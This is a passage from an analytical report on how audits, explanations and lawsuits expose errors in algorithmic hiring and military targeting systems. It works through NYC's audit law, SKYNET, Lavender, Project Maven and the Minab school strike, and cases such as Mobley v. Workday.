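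In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective." According to DLA Piper, the city reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to its hotline never reached DCWP. Complaints are also a poor way to find violations of this law, because an applicant who never received the required notice may not know that the employer used a tool.

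DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and asking companies to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from DCWP in general, citing the agency's new leadership and increased funding and staff. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits, but it would not make a median-based ratio more informative.

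### Several firms, one result

Even a reliable audit may not show which company caused a gap in results between groups. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and laws on hiring systems built from several firms' products. One firm may supply the parser that extracts skills from a résumé, and another may supply the model that ranks applicants, while the employer chooses the cutoff.

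For example, the parser might miss one skill on résumés with an unusual layout that one group uses more often, and the ranking model takes off 5 points for the missing skill. Affected applicants who deserve scores between 75 and 80 still pass if the cutoff is 50, but fail if it is 75. Correcting the parser, removing the penalty or lowering the cutoff would each let them through, so an auditor cannot use the impact ratio to identify one firm as the cause.

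| Party | Controls | Often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The design of the model | How it performs at each employer |
| Employer | The choice of vendor and the settings | How the vendor's model works |
| Auditor | The independent evaluation | Proprietary systems and training data |
| Applicant | Whether to complain or opt out | Scoring methods and filtering criteria |

Sharma and Molamohammadi seem to overstate the problem when they argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. An auditor with full cooperation could send the same résumés through the whole chain, changing one component at a time to see when the gap disappears. But Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, and vendors can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. Parsers, models and cutoffs also change during the year, so an annual audit may describe a combination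 that no longer exists.

Published audits already show signs of this confusion. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits that different employers posted for tools from HireVue, a large hiring vendor. They think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably published results from the same analyses. A reader of one of these audits can't tell whether a gap came from that employer's settings, another employer's applicants or the shared tool.

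### One applicant's rejection

In the four-fifths example, 45 people from the second group would have passed instead of 30 if both groups had had the same pass rate. The audit shows this shortfall of 15 but not which of the 120 rejected applicants should have passed. Some of them may have been unqualified by any reasonable standard. The 11,513 additional passes that Bommasani and colleagues calculated for Black applicants are likewise a total and do not identify any applicant whom pymetrics wrongly rejected.

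A paired-résumé audit comes closer to explaining an individual decision because it tests one résumé at a time. Such a test could show an applicant whether a different name would have changed the result, but only if someone ran the applicant's own résumé through the employer's actual system. If the name made no difference, the applicant would still not know what determined the result.

New York's notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics that a tool assesses and tell applicants how to request another selection process. A rejected applicant may therefore learn that a tool measures planning ability and that the ratio for her group is 0.67. She still cannot tell whether she was rejected for poor planning, for something else the tool measured, or because of a mistake in her file.

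## What investigations have found about targeting systems in use

Militaries do not publish selection rates like those hiring auditors use, so outsiders learn about targeting systems from leaked documents, soldiers' testimony, casualty records and press accounts of unpublished inquiries. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that it is hard to identify a system's exact role in a particular attack without privileged access. A leaked document may reliably show what an agency tested but not what it did with the results, and a soldier may know how colleagues used a program but not how it worked.

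### SKYNET and 55 million phones

The most detailed figures come from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of top-secret slides dated June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published. NSA analysts had linked seven phones to al-Qaeda couriers and wanted to find other phones used in similar ways. They searched among about 55 million phones in Pakistan, using 80 features of the owners' travel and calls.

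To test the model, the analysts set aside one courier's phone at a time, trained on the other six, and checked whether the model could pick out that phone from among 100,000 random phones. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target. With a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier," and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

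The often-quoted figure of 0.008% is therefore in the slides. Applied to the whole phone network, it gives

0.00008 × 55,000,000 = 4,400 people wrongly flagged

At the earlier rate of 0.18%, the number would be about 99,000, as Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated. How bad a list with 4,400 false alarms would be depends on how many real couriers there are, which nobody knows:

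| Real couriers in Pakistan | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,400 | 53% |

The base-rate problem is that even a tiny error rate can produce more false alarms than correct identifications when a model searches a huge population for a very small group.

The figure of 4,400 is also a rough estimate. In a test on 100,000 phones, a rate of 0.008% is only eight false alarms, so chance alone could put the national figure anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how the agency trained the model, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

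That title goes well beyond the slides, which mention no strikes and don't show that the NSA ever acted on everyone above the threshold. The analysts found that the agency already had 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones under surveillance, when chance would have produced fewer than one. They took this as a sign of success, but the overlap measures agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, as Eightfold's test measured agreement with employers' decisions.

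Among phones that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan often traveled to conflict areas to report. The slide lists him as both a member of al-Qaeda and an Al Jazeera employee, so the analysts knew he had a job that could explain his travel. The added training examples may have made such mistakes more likely. The analysts kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so the model learned partly from their existing idea of how a courier travels.

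The slides are strong evidence about a test that the NSA ran more than a decade ago. As Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out, the slides don't show whether the agency later improved or abandoned the method.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Public knowledge of how Israel used Lavender in Gaza depends mainly on six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to *+972 Magazine* for an April 2024 article and said they had worked with such systems during the war. They said Lavender's ratings at one point marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said the army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90% of them correct.

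If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real link to an armed group. The sources do not say how many of them the army attacked. The check depended on the army's own intelligence about who belonged to Hamas, so it could have missed errors that the model and the staff shared.

Lavender's 10% is the share of flagged people who should not be on the list, whereas SKYNET's 0.008% is the share of ordinary people who end up on it. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's roughly two million residents, its false-alarm rate was about 0.2%, more than 20 times SKYNET's. But for 90% of SKYNET's list to be right, there would have to have been almost 80,000 couriers in Pakistan. A military can make a poor system look good by reporting only one of these figures.

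One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also quotes this passage. According to *+972 Magazine*, the main check was whether the person was a man. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

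The Israeli military, which calls Lavender a database, denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and says analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both accounts of how targets are reviewed may be partly right, since the military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. An officer who says he spent 20 seconds on each target is a good source on his own reviews but a weaker one on practice across the army. Logs of when analysts opened and approved each file would settle much of the disagreement, but the military has not released any.

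Later reports often repeat the same testimony. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, cites media investigations that found Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets. Its account should not count as separate confirmation.

Less is known about the Gospel, which suggests buildings to attack. Airwars reports that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory" because it produced targets so quickly. The comparison does not show how many of the buildings were military targets. No error rate comparable to Lavender's has been made public.

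### Somalia before and after Maven

The Pentagon first sent Project Maven's models to Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after, using data from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures.

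| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher number of deaths per strike.

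The higher rate per strike could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The *z* test that auditors use to compare selection rates gives about 1.1 for these numbers, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. The rise in the number of strikes is much harder to attribute to chance, but other things changed besides Maven.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Until then, US forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike.

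Maven may also have had little influence at first. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the program, that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it sometimes helped them spot people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were wrong. The two years after December 2017 therefore include a period when these troops were not using Maven.

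The casualty figures also have problems. Airwars compiles them from official statements, news reports, social media and military documents, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair. US forces have confirmed only five deaths over the same period. The minimums in the Maven comparison add up to 104 for only four years, so that analysis apparently accepted weaker reports or used newer data.

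Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The data doesn't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, but it can't show that Maven made them more dangerous either. A record of whether each strike used Maven would allow a much better comparison, but less information is becoming public. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025.

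### A car in Syria and a student in Iraq

Individual strikes can show more than totals if investigators can establish what the software did. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the vehicle as the one carrying a farm worker named Barakat and two friends home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm.

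Barakat told his story to NPR, while Maven's part in the strike comes from Manson's book and became public only in 2026. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If this account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was in deciding who was inside. A heat map of the detection would have highlighted the car without revealing that error.

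In the second case, the US military could not say whether it had used AI in the air strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq in February 2024. The strike was part of the operation that Schuyler Moore had publicly linked to Maven. The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence.

When Airwars and The Independent asked about the role of AI in the strike, a spokesperson said nothing indicated its use at any point. The spokesperson then undermined that answer by adding that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

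The evidence here is unusually strong because it consists of the military's own statements. Nobody can ask why a model recommended a target if the file doesn't show that a model was used. Recording this seems feasible, since the agency that runs Maven has already created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reported that Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156. Other Iranian figures range from 155 to more than 175.

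The mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at and had not gone astray during an attack on the neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as intentionally targeting a school building, but the finding does not establish that the attackers knew the building was a school. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US government rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

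The best evidence that the record was outdated comes from satellite images. The school stood less than 100 yards from the Revolutionary Guard base and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Amnesty International's finding that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. Anyone with access to such images could have seen the change about ten years before the strike.

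Events inside the US military are less certain. The fullest account is from Bloomberg, as summarized by EconoTimes, and relies on unnamed people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still labeled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven Smart System included it among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars now took minutes.

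The claim about the label fits both Central Command's preliminary assessment and the satellite images. The claim about Maven has less support, because it comes from anonymous sources whose colleagues or superiors may be at fault. Hudson reports in an opinion article that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If so, its involvement in this strike was routine and doesn't show that the school would have been safe without it.

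Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This could be true even if Bloomberg's account is correct, because software that accurately passes on a false label has worked as designed. But the design may have been inadequate, since the platform combines many sources and might have been able to flag a conflict between the label and recent images. Lawfare published an argument that the real problem was the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, with or without AI.

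According to Bloomberg, that process lacked an assessment of the site by specialists in civilian harm before the strike, partly because of staff cuts. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one and cut the Pentagon's center for protecting civilians by about 90%. These specialists might have recognized the school, but one person could not have reviewed all of the more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

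The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. In May, Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the explosion "correlated" with a US attack, wording that does not accept responsibility. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that they were still unpublished on November 26. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

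The military has nevertheless made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also summarizes Bloomberg. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use. Staff have added more public information about civilian activity and now review planned targets more thoroughly before a strike.

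These changes address the reported failure, but Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. If an analyst notices that a building is now a clinic and removes it from one target list, it can still appear on another because of its old label unless someone also updates the database. There are no public figures on how many outdated records the new checks have caught or missed.

### What an explanation would have exposed

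A faithful explanation of Maven's recommendation of the school might have been "recorded as a Revolutionary Guard facility, next to a naval base." An analyst who trusted the database would have seen this as a good reason to approve the target. A note that nobody had checked the label since before 2013 would have been more useful, because the analyst would have known what to verify. Such a note requires only a date and a source for each entry.

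A date on a record helps only if someone acts on it. If thousands of records are old, analysts may learn to ignore the warning, as people ignore an alarm that is always on. The software could instead block every target whose record nobody has checked within, say, a year. That would be more reliable, but it would slow down a system the military adopted for its speed.

An explanation would matter more if the model had used correct data badly. Maven might have ranked the building highly because many people arrived there every morning. A faithful explanation could have revealed this error, which a dated record would not have shown. No public evidence suggests that this happened, but the public could expect to find out only from the inquiry, which has not been published.

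The other cases can be sorted in the same way:

| Failure | Would a faithful explanation expose it? | What else would |
|---|---|---|
| SKYNET's false alarms outnumber its correct results | No | The false-alarm rate and an estimate of the number of couriers |
| SKYNET gives a journalist a high score | Partly, by showing that his travel raised it | A check of his occupation |
| Analysts spend 20 seconds on a Lavender target | No | Logs of each review |
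| Maven detects a car full of civilians | No, since the detection was correct | Evidence about who was in the car |
| The military can't tell whether AI chose a target in Iraq | No | A record of the software used |
| An old label puts a school on a target list | Only that the label mattered | The label's date and source |

Explanations have a clearer use when a detector misreads an image. An Air Force targeting program was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson said it had been trained on the wrong data. Comparing its answers with known objects was enough to expose the problem, but an explanation could have helped engineers find which features of the training images had caused the errors. The Brennan Center cites a similar weakness in Maven, which in 2024 reportedly recognized tanks about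 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow.

### The *Vincennes*

Fatal identification errors also happen without AI. On July 3, 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, did not use machine learning. It correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that the plane was descending toward the ship, as an attacking fighter might.

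In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* misread accurate data during a few minutes of combat. At Minab the data was wrong and, if Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff at Central Command trusted it too much. Neither group would have needed to understand the computer's inner workings to avoid its mistake. The crew needed to read the altitude correctly, and the staff needed a recent picture of the building.

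Aegis recorded its data, so the Navy's investigators could compare what the system showed with what the crew reported. The Pentagon published a censored version of their report in August 1988, less than two months after the attack. The Pentagon has published nothing comparable about the strike on Minab, which took place more than nine months ago.

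## Employment cases and laws on unexplained decisions

Rejected applicants and dismissed workers can use a lawsuit to demand records that an employer or its software vendor would otherwise keep private. Employment cases therefore show how far a claim can proceed without an explanation of the decision, and at what point the lack of one defeats it. The answer depends largely on the type of claim, since European data protection law lets people demand the reasons for a decision, while a US discrimination claim can succeed on statistics about who passed.

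### Teachers who could not check their scores

The Houston school district used a statistical model called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The model compared the test score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. SAS, the company that ran it, treated the equations and code as trade secrets. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' union argued that firing teachers over these scores violated their constitutional right to due process, which bars a public employer from taking away a protected job without a fair procedure.

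The district conceded that teachers could not independently verify their scores, and it did not audit the scores itself. It was also reluctant to correct mistakes, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change other teachers' scores. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and let the due process claim go to trial. He rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, because a public policy needs only a rational connection to its goal. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

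Smith let the teachers' claim proceed because they couldn't check their scores. He never found that any particular score was wrong. To check a score, the teachers needed the data and enough of the calculation to reproduce it. A plain-language summary of the method would not have revealed a typing error in a student's record. Smith also saw no need to make SAS publish its secrets. He wrote that if a public employer's method is too secret for a fair hearing, the remedy is to stop using it.

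The ruling helps few job applicants. Due process binds only public employers, and someone who has not yet been hired usually has no protected interest in the job. Kyle Behm, whom several private employers rejected after a personality test, could not have relied on the ruling.

### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers private companies too. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, and entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved." Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in the Netherlands to enforce these rights, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favor in April 2023.

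Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. The company said employees had reviewed the cases, so the decisions were not solely automated, but the court found too little evidence of this. Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or what qualified them to judge, and their role seemed to be little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, one of the disputed systems gave drivers a fraud probability score. The companies argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help people cheat. The court still ordered them to explain the main criteria and their role in the decisions, so that drivers could check whether the decisions were correct and lawful. Uber did not fully comply, and a district court later ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

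Many employers could avoid these duties by having a person approve each rejection, but the Amsterdam court looked at what the person contributed. A vendor may also have duties. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning should apply to a hiring vendor whose scores largely determine whom a recruiter calls.

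In February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified what the explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

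The word "actually" implies that the explanation must be faithful. A LIME approximation that fits the model poorly around a person's case would not seem to qualify, however clear it is. The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The ruling does not settle which of the many counterfactuals a company must give, so a company could still choose the least embarrassing one.

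The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An applicant may therefore receive only part of the explanation. The court also held that EU law forbids Austria's rule, which had generally let companies refuse access in such cases.

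### Disparate impact, step by step

US law gives rejected applicants no comparable general right to reasons. They can instead bring a disparate impact claim, which challenges a hiring practice for its results and does not require proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin, in 1991. A case has three stages:

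1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job. The employer first requires a license, which 160 of each have. A model then passes 80 of the men and 40 of the women, and interviewers hire half of each remaining group. Women's overall selection rate is half of men's, well below the four-fifths guideline. Because the records show that the gap arose at the model's screening step, the women can challenge the model without knowing any of the features it uses.

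If the employer recorded only the 400 applications and the 60 hires, the plaintiffs could not tell which step caused the gap. Title VII normally requires plaintiffs to prove that each challenged practice has a disparate impact. But if they can show that the elements of the process are "not capable of separation for analysis," the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

This exception matters for opaque models, whose features often work only in combination. An official memorandum on the 1991 law says a court may analyze height and weight requirements as one practice when they are used together to measure strength. By analogy, an applicant should be able to challenge a model's score without identifying the feature responsible. The exception is less likely to cover a chain of separate products, such as a résumé parser followed by a ranking model, if the employer could test them one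 at a time.

At the second stage, opacity can hurt the employer, who has to show that the scores relate to the job, for instance by comparing them with later performance. The employer can do this without explaining the model's calculation, but a model trained to predict who gets interviews provides little evidence that its scores relate to the job itself. An explanation helps the applicant most at the third stage, because an applicant who knows which features create the gap can propose a version of the model without them.

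Age claims fall under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which Congress did not amend in the same way in 1991. The exception for inseparable elements therefore does not apply to them, and the employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The largest current case over hiring software includes age claims.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use software from Workday, a human resources vendor, and says every one rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint because, among other defects, it did not adequately identify a practice that caused a disparity. She let an amended version proceed in July 2024. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied on the number of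 rejections, their timing (some came within an hour of his application, or outside business hours), and the allegation that Workday's systems had learned from biased data.

Such clues can start a lawsuit, but they are weak proof. If each application had an independent 5% chance of success, 100 rejections in a row would happen to about one applicant in 170. With a 2% chance, it would happen to about one in eight.

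Lin rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, but allowed the claim that it acts as the employers' agent. The agent claim depends on how much the software contributes to the decision. Lin reasoned that if employers chose all the criteria, Workday would be no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to sort applicants by age. Vendors who advertise that their model judges applicants are therefore more exposed to liability than those who sell a simple filter.

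In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, called a collective. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) includes those whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically. A "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting, could be enough to include an applicant.

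Under the order's theory, nobody has to explain why a particular applicant was rejected. The injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants who want the court to stop the practice don't have to prove that they were qualified or would have been hired. Applicants seeking damages may have to prove more. Lin reasoned that the plaintiffs could prove the disparate impact with statistics covering everyone, even if employers gave the ratings different weight.

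In March 2026 Lin dismissed the disability claim of one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint contained no facts about how Workday's tools disadvantaged people with physical disabilities (HR Dive, 2026). The plaintiffs then alleged that the tools picked up career gaps, medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery, and Lin accepted this version in June. To continue her claim, the plaintiff had to guess which features the model used, and she has not yet proved that she guessed correctly.

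### The missing data

To prove the age claim, the plaintiffs need three facts about many applications: the applicant's age or a substitute such as graduation year, the result from Workday's tool, and what happened to the application next. In 2025 Lin expected Workday to be able to obtain much of this data, because its contracts with employers allow it to disclose their data under a court order.

In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that the exception for court orders did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that the contracts make employers the owners of the data, so the plaintiffs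 may have to subpoena each employer. The plaintiffs' lawyers also lost time. Workday had supplied a customer list in October 2025, but they sent no subpoenas to outside companies, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California criticized them for this in an earlier order.

Beeler also let Workday withhold its bias tests under attorney-client privilege, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs objected that Workday refers to its testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing. Workday told HR Dive that it tests its tools rigorously, but under the ruling applicants cannot see the results.

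Workday must produce the workforce reports it files with the government as an employer, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. The standard annual report, the EEO-1, counts employees by job category, sex and race but not by age, so it cannot supply the missing statistics for the age claim.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data did not include ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If these descriptions are accurate, the age claim is short of evidence at the first stage of a disparate impact case, before the question of how the model works comes up.

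Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But these reports come from people who joined the case because employers had turned them down. Suppose 10% of older and younger applicants pass at employers without the feature, while only 5% of older applicants pass at employers with it. Rejected older applicants would describe the same experience at both, so only pass rates by age could reveal the difference.

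In a separate filing, Workday opposes the plaintiffs' request to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which it says would include millions of applicants. It stresses that the three disputed features came from two companies and were trained on different data, and that each employer decides whether to use them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but each would need much the same statistics and have far less money at stake to cover their cost.

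In March, Lin ruled in the case that the ADEA lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims, although federal appeals courts in two other regions have held the opposite. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling early. In June she dismissed one of the race claims but allowed claims under California law by people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California.

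### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

The lawsuit against Eightfold does not depend on group statistics. The plaintiffs, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, argue that the company's applicant scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 law that also covers background checks for jobs. If they are, employers must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can then dispute errors with the company that compiled the report. Kistler and Bhaumik say they were not asked for permission, given a copy or given a chance to dispute errors.

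According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs would only have to show that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that the scores were biased or even wrong. Each willful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000, so the total for a million applicants would be between $100 million and $1 billion.

The case has moved from state to federal court. Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the FCRA claims and argued in July 2026 that it is a software company and does not compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The source of the data is therefore central, because an employer that uses rented software to analyze its own applicants' résumés looks much less like a reporting agency's customer than one that buys a profile assembled from outside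 sources.

A victory would mainly give applicants access to the data about them. This would help someone whose file contains another person's job history, but it might not tell them why they scored badly. When people request their files, the FCRA lets reporting agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors." An applicant could see the score if it is part of the report that the employer must give them, but the law does not require anyone to explain how the model produced it.

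### The federal retreat and the states' response

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC, which had supported Mobley earlier in his case, deleted the AI guidance it had cited there. In June 2026 the Justice Department argued that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines conflict with Title VII. According to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026), attorneys general from 14 states replied in September that disparate impact claims remain lawful and that they would enforce them.

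An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. The EEOC can demand an employer's hiring records during an investigation, before anyone files a lawsuit. Without its help, applicants have to get past a motion to dismiss before they see any data, and the search for evidence can take a long time after that, as it has in the Workday case.

Several states have passed their own rules. Illinois has banned the use of AI with discriminatory effects in employment decisions since January 2026. Under Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, an employer's use of automated technology is no defense to a discrimination claim. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls this the strictest such provision in any state. The applicant still has to prove discrimination, which for a disparate impact claim again requires outcome statistics. Connecticut's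 human rights commission may take an employer's anti-bias testing into account.

Colorado first passed a broader law that would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it as unconstitutional, and the Justice Department joined the suit, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports that a judge suspended enforcement in April 2026 after both sides asked for a pause. In May, Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189, which focuses on what people learn about a decision and how they can respond.

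These state laws and the EU's AI Act differ in what they give an applicant:

| Law | What the applicant gets | Kind of information | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules | Notice before use; on request, the tool's logic and how its output affected the decision | Explanation | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice; after a rejection, a description of the tool's role; a chance to correct data and ask for human review | Explanation and data record | January 1, 2027 |
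| Connecticut SB 5 | Notice of the tool's purpose, name, data categories and assessment methods | General description of the tool | October 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Notice; on request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation | December 2, 2027 |

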